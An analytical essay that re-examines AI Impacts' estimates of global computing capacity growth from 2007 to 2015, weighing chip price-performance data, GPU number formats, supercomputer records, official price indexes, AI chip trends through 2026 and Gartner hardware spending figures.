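We can check that with one processor, Intel's Core i5-4430, which is the 2014 entry in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series of computing prices. According to AI Impacts, they rated it at 607 MIPS per dollar and seem to have used a price of $48, which implies about 29,000 MIPS. The chip reached 15.7 GFLOP/s in a benchmark test, so one FLOP/s corresponded to about 1.9 IPS on this chip. Correcting by that factor would raise the range for annual growth in 2007–15 from 0–29 percent to 8–39 percent.

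The correction may be quite different for graphics chips, which dominate the 2007 inventory and have the least certain conversion to IPS.

### Two prices that barely differ

AI Impacts valued the world's hardware in 2007 at $1 trillion, using a price of $5 per billion IPS. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, its published stock for 2015 was worth $0.6 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Growth in capacity is growth in value times growth in price-performance:

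low: 0.6 × (5 / 3) = 1.0

high: 4.5 × (5 / 3) = 7.5

These are the 1-fold and 7.5-fold increases that AI Impacts reported. Cheaper computing contributes a factor of only 1.67 to each, whereas at the inventory's average rates the typical device became 24 to 50 times faster every eight years. With a factor as small as 1.67, near-zero growth follows almost automatically unless people spent far more on hardware.

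The two prices come from different lists, for different kinds of hardware. The $5 is for ordinary processors and comes from Muehlhauser and Rieber, while the $3 is for combinations of a processor and a graphics card. The first list alone can't settle whether growth slowed, because its last entry, the i5-4430 in 2014, is doubtful. At the listed price of $48, that processor provides 607 MIPS per dollar, so a billion IPS cost $1.65, a third of the 2007 price. But the cheapest price that AI Impacts could find for it was $175, which puts a billion IPS at about $6, more than in 2007.

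The earlier part of the list also looks odd. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) puts the list's starting point in 2000 at roughly 0.2 MIPS per dollar. The 2007 price equals 200 MIPS per dollar, so price-performance would have risen 1,000-fold in seven years and then at most threefold in the next seven. A slowdown that sharp looks more like a change in what the list covers, perhaps from whole computers to bare chips, than a change in the market.

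### What $3 bought in 2015

In March 2015, before it settled on $3, AI Impacts looked at a Wikipedia table whose latest price was less than a tenth of the prices it had found itself. It tried for about half an hour to confirm the lower price, failed, and called the table dubious.

AI Impacts' later data also suggested that its 2015 price estimate was too high. *Current FLOPS prices* (2017) gives a range of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOP/s and describes the 2015 figure as 10 to 100 times the current estimate for graphics chips. AI Impacts did not believe that prices had fallen so far in two years, and attributed the gap to "error and noise". By January 2018 it had put a warning on its page of 2015 prices. The newer data implied that the price had been below $1 per GFLOP/s since 2008.

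The number format alone could explain most of the gap, although AI Impacts thought that differences in measurement were too small to explain it. The 2015 prices came from two benchmark tests, LINPACK and DGEMM, which normally use 64-bit numbers. Consumer graphics cards are slow at 64-bit arithmetic because games do not need it, and AI Impacts (2017) found that some chips were up to 32 times slower at it than at 32-bit arithmetic.

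Nvidia's consumer cards of 2014 and 2015 had that full 32-fold penalty. The table uses launch prices and peak speeds. A HEXUS launch review gives the same prices and 32-bit speeds for the GTX 970 and GTX 980.

| Card | Launch | Price | 32-bit speed (GFLOP/s) | Price per GFLOP/s, 32-bit | Price per GFLOP/s, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 970 | Sept 2014 | $329 | 3,920 | $0.08 | $2.69 |
| GTX 980 | Sept 2014 | $549 | 4,981 | $0.11 | $3.53 |
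| GTX 960 | Jan 2015 | $199 | 2,413 | $0.08 | $2.64 |
| GTX 980 Ti | June 2015 | $649 | 6,054 | $0.11 | $3.43 |
| GTX 950 | Aug 2015 | $159 | 1,825 | $0.09 | $2.79 |

The prices in the last column are close to the $3.22 to $4.17 that AI Impacts found for its six combinations of processor and graphics card. Each of these cards cost about $3 or about 10 cents per GFLOP/s, depending on the number format.

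The match may be partly luck. AI Impacts included the cost of a processor and used measured speeds, which are lower than peak speeds. Its 2017 survey also lists graphics chips and similar processors that delivered 64-bit arithmetic for $0.30 to $0.80 per GFLOP/s at peak speed, so $3 was not the lowest price even for 64-bit arithmetic. Still, the 32-bit price is a better comparison with the 2007 inventory, because consumer graphics chips used 32-bit arithmetic at the time.

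### The 2015 estimate at 10 cents

With the same spending as before and a price of $0.10 per GFLOP/s, the calculation becomes:

$300 billion / $0.10 = 3 × 10^12 GFLOP/s = 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s

$1,500 billion / $0.10 = 1.5 × 10^13 GFLOP/s = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s

Tripling these purchases, as AI Impacts did, gives a stock of 9 × 10^21 to 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is 30 times the equivalent figures at $3, and implies growth of 61 to 97 percent a year over the eight years from the end of 2007. Correcting for growth in purchases reduces the stock to 6 × 10^21 to 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s and growth to 54 to 85 percent a year, but at these rates there is almost no slowdown.

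The lower price also weakens the case against Naik's guess. At this price, hardware capable of 10^22 FLOP/s, the bottom of his range, would have cost about $330 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GWP instead of 13 percent, but the top of his range would still have cost about 40 percent.

These growth rates use peak speeds. AI Impacts believed peak figures were anywhere from slightly optimistic to ten times too high. If real speeds were half of peak, the effective price would be 20 cents and growth would be 42 to 71 percent.

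### Why 10 cents gives an upper bound

Most hardware spending went on laptops, phones, servers and storage rather than graphics cards, and only part of it paid for processors. The four processors in a $30,000 server that AI Impacts priced in 2015 cost $22,000.

Other ways of buying computing capacity were also much more expensive. In 2015 the cheapest stand-alone processor in AI Impacts' survey cost $11 per GFLOP/s. In 2017 a top supercomputer still cost about $3 per GFLOP/s, and renting a large virtual machine from Amazon for three years cost $158 per GFLOP/s.

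Suppose that some share of the money bought graphics chips at $0.10 per GFLOP/s and the rest bought ordinary processors at $11:

average speed per dollar = share / 0.10 + (1 − share) / 11

| Share of spending on graphics chips | Average price per GFLOP/s | Annual growth, 2007–15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.10 | 54 to 85% |
| 30% | $0.33 | 34 to 61% |
| 10% | $0.92 | 19 to 43% |
| 2.4% | $3.00 | 5 to 25% |

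The last row reproduces AI Impacts' price, so $3 could have been a fair average for all hardware even though it was far too high for graphics cards. Whether it was fair depends almost entirely on the share of the world's hardware spending that went to graphics chips, which AI Impacts did not estimate in 2016.

The price of ordinary processors is also uncertain. AI Impacts found a processor priced at $0.71 per GFLOP/s in 2017, but distrusted the figure because different versions of the benchmark gave results that differed by a factor of five. If $0.71 was also right for 2015, growth would have been 23 to 48 percent a year even without graphics chips. This range is again generous because it assumes all the money was spent on processors.

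### What the 2023 estimate adds

AI Impacts' 2023 estimate starts from spending on graphics chips alone, so it avoids the question of shares. AI Impacts took the market's size from consulting firms' reports for 2017 to 2022 and assumed slow growth before 2017 and fast growth afterwards. It then applied price trends for 32-bit or similar arithmetic and got a best guess of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21.

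Google's TPUs made up less than 1 percent of the total. Seven data centres seemed to have them, and AI Impacts knew the capacity of only the one in Oklahoma. Even if all seven had been as large, TPUs would have added only 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The size of the graphics market is a bigger uncertainty. The full consulting reports were behind paywalls, and AI Impacts inferred from a sample that they covered graphics circuits inside other chips as well as separate cards. If the reports covered only separate cards, the estimate could be much too low. AI Impacts checked its total against PaLM, a Google language model that took 64 days to train, and calculated that training had used about 0.01 percent of the world's capacity. That seemed plausible, but a total several times larger or smaller would probably have seemed plausible too.

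The 2023 best guess implies growth of 14 to 51 percent a year when compared with AI Impacts' range for the end of 2015. If the 2023 figure also varies across its range, growth could have been between −1 and 66 percent a year. The two estimates also cover different hardware and mostly use different number formats.

The 2023 estimate is more useful as a check on the 10-cent calculation, which gave at least 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 2015, more than the best guess for 2023. Computing capacity did not shrink between 2015 and 2023, so only a small part of hardware spending in 2015 must have gone to graphics chips.

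Working backwards from 2023 gives a rough upper limit on the total capacity of graphics chips in 2015. The best guess relies on a trend from Epoch AI in which FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by about 33 percent a year. If yearly spending on graphics chips did not fall, their total capacity grew at least that fast, so it was at most 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. That is about 8 percent of what $300 billion a year would have bought at 10 cents, and about 2 percent of what $1,500 billion a year would have bought.

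A lower price for 2015 cannot explain the whole slowdown. The inventory puts graphics chips at about 1.8 × 10^20 IPS in 2007. Growth from there to 5.1 × 10^20 in 2015 is only 14 percent a year, well below the 33 percent that the same trend implies, so the 2007 figure does not fit the series.

Carrying the calculation back to the end of 2007 gives at most 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the inventory's figure. The most likely reason is that Hilbert and López's conversion counted each FLOP/s of a graphics chip as several IPS. But the 2023 estimate could also be too low. Its high version uses the most cost-effective cards, and Epoch AI found that their price-performance doubles only every 2.95 years. If spending on graphics chips was flat, carrying the high version back at that pace gives about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 2007, which agrees with the inventory.

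Assuming spending did not fall, the computing capacity of graphics chips grew by at least 26 percent a year on the slower price trend and 33 percent on the faster one. Any rise in spending would add to these rates. They are inferred from price trends rather than from independent measurements of the stock, but they use the same unit and method at the start and end of the period, which the original comparison did not.

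The same approach gives a rough range for all hardware. AI Impacts quotes revenue of about $320 billion for 2007. If spending went from there to between $300 billion and $1,500 billion in 2015, and the mix of hardware did not change, then:

low: 0.99 × 1.33 ≈ 1.31

high: 1.21 × 1.33 ≈ 1.61

Capacity would have grown by 31 to 61 percent a year. The upper end is doubtful because the high spending figure for 2015 probably includes items under hardware that the 2007 figure excludes.

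### Other measures of growth

Data-centre and supercomputer records do not depend on the inventory or on AI Impacts' prices. Each covers only part of the world's computing:

| Measure | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines in data centres | 2010–18 | 26% |
| Physical servers in data centres | 2010–18 | 3% |
| Speed of the 500th-fastest supercomputer | 1994–2008 | 90% |
| The same | about 2009–14 | 55% |
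| Combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Nov 2013–Nov 2016 | 39% |
| The same | Nov 2016–June 2026 | 42% |

The data-centre figures come from an article in *Science* by Masanet, Shehabi, Koomey and colleagues. Koomey (2020) reported in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that the number of "compute instances" in the world's data centres rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level by 2018. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* gives the same increase as 550 percent.

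The amount of computing in an instance can vary. The number of physical servers rose by only 30 percent, so the average server hosted five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010. Part of that increase came from filling servers that had been mostly idle, which raises effective capacity but not installed capacity. An instance in 2018 may also have been faster than one in 2010, which the count does not reflect. Installed capacity would have grown as fast as the number of instances if servers became about 22 percent faster each year, which is plausible. The count also leaves out every PC, phone and game console.

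PC and phone sales figures would only partly fill that gap, because they do not include speed, which accounts for most of the growth in the inventory.

In a comment on AI Impacts' page, a reader tried to include speed in an estimate for November 2021. The reader assumed 4 billion personal computers with a few trillion FLOP/s each, but then used 3 billion FLOP/s in the calculation, which made the total 1,000 times too small. Using 3 trillion gives 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or growth of 34 percent a year since the 2007 inventory. If the average machine had only 300 billion FLOP/s, which is possible if many were phones and cheap laptops, growth would be 14 percent a year.

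Supercomputers have by far the most consistent record. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year by their measured speed on LINPACK, so the test and the number format stay the same. The combined speed of the 500 machines grew 24 percent in the year to November 2014, from 250 to 309 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2014). It grew 36 percent the next year, to 420 petaflop/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2015), and 60 percent the year after that, to 672 petaflop/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2016). All three editions describe a noticeable slowdown from the long-term trend.

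The speed of the last machine on the list grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008, and by about 55 percent a year over the five years to 2014, eWeek reported. HPCwire (2015) also dates the slowdown to 2008. It gives 55 percent as the annual growth in the average speed of all 500 machines since 2013, but this cannot be right, because the average of 500 machines must grow at the same rate as their total, which grew by only 30 percent a year between November 2013 and November 2015.

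The slowdown in supercomputer growth is the best evidence that some slowdown was real, because a change of units cannot explain it. But supercomputers are a tiny part of the world's capacity. Their combined 420 petaflop/s in November 2015 was 0.03 to 0.2 percent of AI Impacts' estimate for all hardware that year.

Supercomputer buyers are also unusual. Kogge and Resnick (2014) found in *Yearly Update* that the average speed of the ten fastest machines grew about 1.8-fold a year both before and after 2004, when processor clock speeds stopped rising. Builders kept up the pace by using many more processor cores. Households and offices had less reason to add cores, so growth in the speed of their computers may have slowed earlier or more sharply than it did for supercomputers.

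Growth has also varied within the list. By June 2026 the machines' combined speed had reached 18.74 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It had grown by 42 percent a year since November 2016, while the speed of the 500th machine had grown by only 24 percent a year.

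## Did computing stop getting cheaper so quickly?

Computing kept getting cheaper after 2007, but more slowly than in the 1990s. In 2016 AI Impacts suggested slower price declines as one possible reason for weak growth in capacity. Later evidence makes this a good explanation for a slowdown in that growth, but not for a halt.

### The long-run record

Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, compared 187 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers, by the cost of performing a standard set of operations. There was little progress before 1940. From then until 2002, the computing speed a dollar bought grew by close to 50 percent a year after inflation, or tenfold about every six years. Growth was slower between 1960 and 1980 and reached about 80 percent a year after 1990.

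Economists often report the same trend as a fall in price, which makes it look slower. If speed per dollar rises by 80 percent a year, the price of a given speed falls by 44 percent, because the new price is 1 / 1.8, or about 56 percent, of the old one.

AI Impacts compared Nordhaus's work with three other records and concluded that speed per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. Over 75 years, a tenfold rise had taken about eight years when speed was measured in FLOP/s and five or six when it was measured in IPS. Only two of the four records continue past 2002, so the four-year trend is best supported for the 1980s and 1990s.

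### What AI Impacts found in 2017

In 2017 AI Impacts checked whether the trend still held. It found two usable datasets, both for graphics chips, which offered the cheapest computing. One came from Wikipedia's lists of launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds. The best speed per dollar on those lists had risen at a rate between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten years, so a tenfold rise took 10 to 16 years.

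The other came from PassMark, a company that publishes its own benchmark results alongside current prices. AI Impacts used archived copies of PassMark's page of best-value graphics chips. It took the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the cheapest entries appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. By this measure, speed per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in 12 years.

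Neither series slowed between 2011 and 2017. Either the slowdown came before 2011, or the new measures differed from the old ones in a way that made progress look slower. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, thought the difference in measures was probably not the reason. But she also found that the new prices did not match past trends, and some were much lower than those trends predicted. She suspected bad unit conversions, or a period of faster progress that the data had missed.

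### How much of the slowdown prices can explain

Capacity growth combines growth in spending with growth in speed per dollar. The table uses an assumed spending growth of 5 percent a year throughout, so all the differences in capacity growth come from speed per dollar.

| Time for speed per dollar to rise tenfold | Annual growth in speed per dollar | Annual growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 78% | 87% |
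| 10 years | 26% | 32% |
| 16 years | 15% | 21% |

If price declines slowed from the rate in the first row to those in the other two, capacity growth would fall from 87 percent to between 21 and 32 percent. That is around the top of AI Impacts' range of 0 to 25 percent.

Slower gains in speed per dollar could not by themselves have brought growth in computing capacity down to zero. Speed per dollar was still rising by 15 to 26 percent a year, so spending would also have had to fall by 13 to 21 percent a year.

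The starting point of 78 percent a year is probably too high for the computers that most people bought. Hilbert and López found that general-purpose capacity grew by 61 percent a year from 1986 to 2007. If speed per dollar had grown by 78 percent a year, spending would have fallen by about 9 percent a year while the number of devices rose by 8 percent. The average price of a device would have dropped by 2007 to about a fortieth of its 1986 level.

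If spending instead grew by 5 percent a year, the inventory implies that speed per dollar grew by about 53 percent:

1.61 / 1.05 = 1.53

Nordhaus notes that the benchmarks concentrate on high-end workstations and heavy calculation, so records of the best machines might overstate progress for ordinary buyers. In a preliminary comparison, programs such as spreadsheets and word processors had sped up significantly less between 1992 and 2002. The slowdown is smaller if it starts from 53 percent, but a fall to 15–26 percent is still large.

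### When the slowdown began

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For ordinary processors, they combined chip prices with scores from SPEC, an industry body that designs performance tests. For graphics chips, they used Epoch AI's data on 32-bit speed per dollar.

Their tables are easy to misread. The rates have percent signs but are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so a rate of 9.0 means that speed per dollar rose by 23 percent a year, not 9. Converted to ordinary growth rates, the results are:

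| Annual growth in speed per dollar | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| Graphics chips (from 2006) | – | 39% | 21% |
| Both, if graphics chips reach a weight of 5% | 57% | 23% | 4% |
| Both, if graphics chips reach a weight of 50% | 57% | 23% | 21% |

Coyle and Hampton's price results do not support their conclusion that the slowdown came in the mid-2010s and not earlier in the century. Growth fell by more than half after 2005, both for ordinary processors and in the two combined series. In the combined series that gives graphics chips more weight, growth hardly slowed any further after 2015. The later date does fit one of their measures of speed without price, the score for running many tasks at once, which kept rising at about its old pace until 2015.

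They also chose 2005 and 2015 as break years in advance, so their results cannot show exactly when the trend changed. The 3 percent figure for ordinary processors after 2015 also depends heavily on one of the four SPEC measures. On that measure, the cost of computing rose by about 15 percent a year, while on the other three, speed per dollar grew by about 9 percent a year on average.

Coyle and Hampton's result for graphics chips in 2006–15, 39 percent a year, is well above AI Impacts' 15 to 26 percent. AI Impacts followed the best-value chips over a slightly later period, while Coyle and Hampton fitted a trend through 470 observations, good value or not. If spending grew by 5 percent a year, their rates imply that capacity grew by 29 percent a year for ordinary processors and 46 percent for graphics chips. Both figures are within the 25 to 60 percent range that comparable estimates of capacity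 support.

If the price slowdown began around 2005, part of it came too early to explain a change after 2007. Some of its effect should already be in Hilbert and López's figures, which do show slower growth in general-purpose capacity after 2000.

Changes in chip manufacturing make a date around 2005 plausible. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, explains the economics with a simple identity:

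cost per transistor = cost per area of silicon × area per transistor

The cost per area of silicon barely rose over long periods. Until the mid-1990s, manufacturers halved the area of a transistor about every three years, which gave buyers 26 percent more transistors per dollar each year. They then began halving it every two years, which raised the annual gain to 41 percent.

Speed per dollar was growing by about 78 percent a year in the 1990s, so cheaper transistors left a large part to explain:

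1.78 / 1.41 = 1.26

Much of the other 26 percent a year came from higher clock speeds, meaning that chips took more steps per second. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips gave off too much heat. Manufacturers added more cores instead, but extra cores help only with work that can be split up.

The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and Intel needed about five years to bring out its next generation. If the cost per transistor halves every five years, a dollar buys only 15 percent more transistors each year. Even Intel's earlier gains were smaller than the ideal of halving the area per transistor with each generation. The average reduction was 38 percent, because the wiring between transistors became more complex.

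### The dispute over official chip prices

Official US statistics suggested a much sharper slowdown, in which processors almost stopped getting cheaper. The Producer Price Index for microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that most of this change came from the way Intel set or published its list prices.

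The official index appears to have followed the list price of each chip over time. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $200 and a year later launches one twice as fast for the same price. The index falls by half if Intel cuts the old chip to $100, but it doesn't change if the old chip stays at $200, even though $200 now buys twice the speed.

Intel's pricing changed in this way. Within a year of launch, it cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 60 percent of those introduced between 2004 and 2009 and about 20 percent of later ones. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or was giving unpublished discounts.

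To avoid the problem, they used only prices from each chip's first year on sale. They estimated how price varied with a chip's SPEC score, and then how much the price of a chip with a given score fell each year. They did the same with technical specifications, such as clock speed and number of cores, in place of the score.

| Annual change in the price of Intel desktop processors | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
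|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Same SPEC score | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Same technical specifications | −41% | −18% | −14% |

There is a large slowdown with technical specifications but none with SPEC scores, even though both rows use only first-year prices.

Flamm used technical specifications and all of Intel's list prices, and found that prices fell by 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004 but by only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argued that SPEC scores alone are not enough, because specifications affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. He simulated a market in which the true price cut was $10, and a regression that used only speed estimated a cut of $75.

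Flamm also cited work by Sawyer and So, who repeated the SPEC calculation for the years after 2009. When they added technical specifications, the estimated price declines became much smaller. To check for hidden discounts, Flamm compared Intel's list prices with internet retail prices for 163 processor models. The relationship between the two did not change after 2006, which is evidence against large unpublished discounts on older chips. But the retail data end in 2010, just as Intel was ending most of its remaining list-price cuts.

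Byrne and colleagues had a strong argument against relying on specifications. When they used specifications in their own regression, the results implied that chips did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising. Flamm's method has a related weakness. It gives each chip design its own price level, so if Intel replaces a design with a faster one at the same price, the regression attributes the improvement to the design and shows no fall in price.

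Neither side's price index measures speed per dollar, which is what matters for computing capacity. In the first-year regressions for 2006–13, a chip that was 10 percent faster cost 22 to 31 percent more. The SPEC-based index therefore counts a small gain in speed as a large fall in price.

A simpler calculation gives a more useful figure. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average SPEC score of new desktop chips rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, and their average launch price fell by about 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013:

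1.29 / 0.89 = 1.45

Buyers of new desktop chips therefore got about 45 percent more speed per dollar each year. Coyle and Hampton's estimate of 23 percent for 2005–15 is much lower, but their SPEC data mostly cover high-end servers. Both rates are far above what the official index implied for 2009–13.

Flamm's evidence for a broader slowdown extends beyond Intel to memory prices, which in the most recent five years had generally fallen no more than half as fast as in earlier decades. It is quite possible that chip prices began falling more slowly and that the official index greatly exaggerated the slowdown.

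### New kinds of chip and smaller number formats

Most price-performance series follow one kind of chip or one number format. When such a series slows, buyers can still get cheaper computing by moving their work to a different chip or format.

In AI Impacts' 2017 data on graphics chips, 64-bit speed per dollar did not improve over five years and even fell markedly. AI Impacts attributed this to manufacturers giving up 64-bit performance to improve 32-bit performance. Someone tracking only 64-bit arithmetic would have thought progress had ended, even though games and other programs that needed only 32 bits kept getting cheaper to run.

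Changing number formats can produce a large gain, but only once. If a program moves from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic on a card that is 32 times faster at 32-bit, the gain spread over eight years is equivalent to 54 percent more speed per dollar each year.

AI developers have since moved to even smaller formats. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can use 8 bits gets twice the speed for the same price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed so that chips of different ages can be compared, which leaves out the faster formats on newer chips.

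*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, takes the argument about new chip types much further. It argues that every type of computing hardware improves quickly and then levels off, but that a new type has always taken over in time. On this view, forecasters who study only graphics chips will be too pessimistic. The essay extends a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900, and suggests that speed per dollar could rise about 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2030.

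A 1,000-fold rise in seven years requires growth of 168 percent a year. AI chips have improved by about 49 percent a year since 2023, which would give a 16-fold rise over the same period. One commenter, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's price list to show that each 100-fold improvement had taken longer than the last: six years to 2003, nine to 2012 and eleven to 2023. Other readers pointed to physical limits and to the difficulty of comparing chips whose advertised speeds refer to different kinds of arithmetic. Changes in hardware have kept progress going, but they have not made it accelerate as the essay predicts.

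The cost of completing a task can fall much faster than the cost of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for advanced models. Hardware that improves by 49 percent a year contributes a factor of only 1.49 to that decline. Most of the rest must come from other sources, such as better models and software, which do not add to computing capacity.

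### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). At the central rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and rises tenfold in just under six years.

For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them. It covered 24 types of chip, so the result depends on what people bought, not only on the best chip available. To compare number formats, it multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement. A developer who also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over three years would add 26 percent a year, for a total gain of about 88 percent a year.

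Progress was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's Hopper chips. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. In late 2025 the main chips compared as follows:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending in the last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
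| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Google's and Amazon's chips look cheapest partly because the two companies make them for their own use. Epoch AI valued those chips at what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, but its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit margin. An outside buyer would probably pay more for a TPU than the price in the table.

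Because progress is so uneven, the estimated growth rate depends on the dates chosen. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, not 49. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, and performs about 200 times as well, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. That is growth of 49 percent a year over nine years.

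That is close to Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2002 and about twice the fastest rate that AI Impacts found in 2017. But AI Impacts used 32-bit speeds, while Epoch AI's figures include the parts of a chip that do only the matrix arithmetic AI models need, so someone who runs other programs on the same chip gains less.

### Shortages and rising prices in 2026

The dashboard in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives 49 percent a year. The underlying series ends in 2025, so this figure is not evidence that progress continued in 2026.

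Several prices rose sharply in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter. Server manufacturers raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had risen, and some buyers delayed or abandoned projects.

Renting also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis reported a 40 percent rise in the rental price of an H100 and attributed it to a surge in demand. Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that a Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour in April, up 48 percent in 60 days. For someone who rents, a 40 percent increase cancels about ten months of progress at 49 percent a year.

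But rent is the price of using an existing chip. It can rise because demand has outgrown supply, even if each dollar spent on new hardware buys as much speed as before. Growth in installed capacity depends on the purchase price of new hardware.

Purchase prices appear to be rising too. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for rented computing, cites a report in The Information that prices are increasing by around 17 percent on GB300 systems and their successor, the Vera Rubin VR200, for orders shipping from early 2027. A 17 percent increase for the same machine reduces speed per dollar by 15 percent. About five months of progress at the recent rate would offset that.

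The price change between generations is larger. Akash Network also cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that a VR200 rack, a cabinet of linked chips, costs around $7.8 million, compared with $3.99 million for a GB300 rack. The new rack has to be 1.95 times as fast to keep speed per dollar unchanged. If it arrives a year later, it has to be 2.9 times as fast to match 49 percent annual growth in speed per dollar.

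More expensive memory also affects phones and PCs, whose speed per dollar was already improving more slowly. If memory made up a tenth of a PC's cost, a fivefold rise in memory prices would make the PC 40 percent more expensive. Even at the 23 percent a year that Coyle and Hampton's data imply for 2005–15, improvements in processors would take about 20 months to offset that increase.

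## Did buyers spend less on hardware, or get less from it?

World spending on computing hardware barely grew between 2007 and 2015. This slowed the growth of capacity, but spending would have had to fall steeply to stop it. AI Impacts suggested in 2016 that people might have spent less because extra hardware no longer brought large returns. Falling returns can slow the growth of capacity only by leading people to buy less.

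### How far spending would have had to fall

If speed per dollar rose by 15 to 26 percent a year, as in AI Impacts' 2017 data, spending would have had to fall by 13 to 21 percent a year for purchases of capacity to stay level. The research firm Gartner put the world's spending on computing hardware at $381 billion in 2008, up 2.8 percent from 2007, according to Health Imaging's *Worldwide IT spending to drop 3.8% in 2009*. Spending in 2007 was therefore about $371 billion, and eight years of such declines would have reduced it to between $58 billion and $121 billion in 2015.

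Actual spending was far higher. In March 2015, Gartner (2015) expected people to spend $226 billion that year on PCs and ultramobiles (light portable computers) alone.

### What buyers spent

The revenue figures that AI Impacts collected are hard to compare from year to year, probably because their definitions of hardware differ. The 2012 figure of $418 billion almost matches the $420 billion that Gartner forecast for "computing hardware" that year, according to CDRinfo. Gartner later switched to two broader categories, "devices" and "data center systems". Devices include mobile phones, tablets and printers, and in early 2015 PCs and ultramobiles made up only a third of expected device spending.

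Estimates of total IT spending vary just as widely. Forrester's *IT Spending To Rebound In 2010* (2010) forecast $1.6 trillion for that year, while Gartner's total for 2008 was $3.4 trillion, more than half of it for telecom.

Growth rates measured under a single definition are more useful than levels. The table combines Gartner figures from Health Imaging, Mission Critical Magazine and CDRinfo with later ones from Gartner (2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017).

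| Year | Category | Spending ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Computing hardware | 381 | +2.8% |
| 2009 | Computing hardware | 335 | −12% |
| 2010 (forecast) | Computing hardware | 365 | +9.1% |
| 2011 | Computing hardware | 404 | +7.4% |
| 2012 (forecast) | Computing hardware | 420 | +3.4% |
| 2013 | Devices and data centre systems | 817 | +0.9% |
| 2014 | Devices and data centre systems | 835 | +2.3% |
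| 2015 | Devices and data centre systems | 821 | −4.6% |
| 2016 | Devices and data centre systems | 805 | −2.1% |
| 2017 (forecast) | Devices and data centre systems | 816 | +1.4% |
| 2018 (forecast) | Devices and data centre systems | 829 | +1.6% |

The changes do not always match the levels because Gartner revised its earlier figures. By 2016, for example, it had raised its estimate of data centre spending in 2014 from $142 billion to about $166 billion. Each change except the one for 2009 is based on growth rates that Gartner published with that year's figures. The 2009 level is calculated from the 2010 forecast and its growth rate. The 12 percent fall compares that level with a 2008 figure from an earlier release, in which Gartner forecast a fall of 14.9 percent.

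Multiplying the yearly changes in spending from 2008 to 2015 gives a total increase of 8 percent, or about 1 percent a year, which is less than inflation. If speed per dollar rose by 15 to 26 percent a year, purchases of capacity grew by 16 to 27 percent a year. The spending estimate is rough because it joins a narrow category to a broad one and includes forecasts. Even if spending fell by 3 percent a year, purchases of capacity would still have grown by 12 to 22 percent a year.

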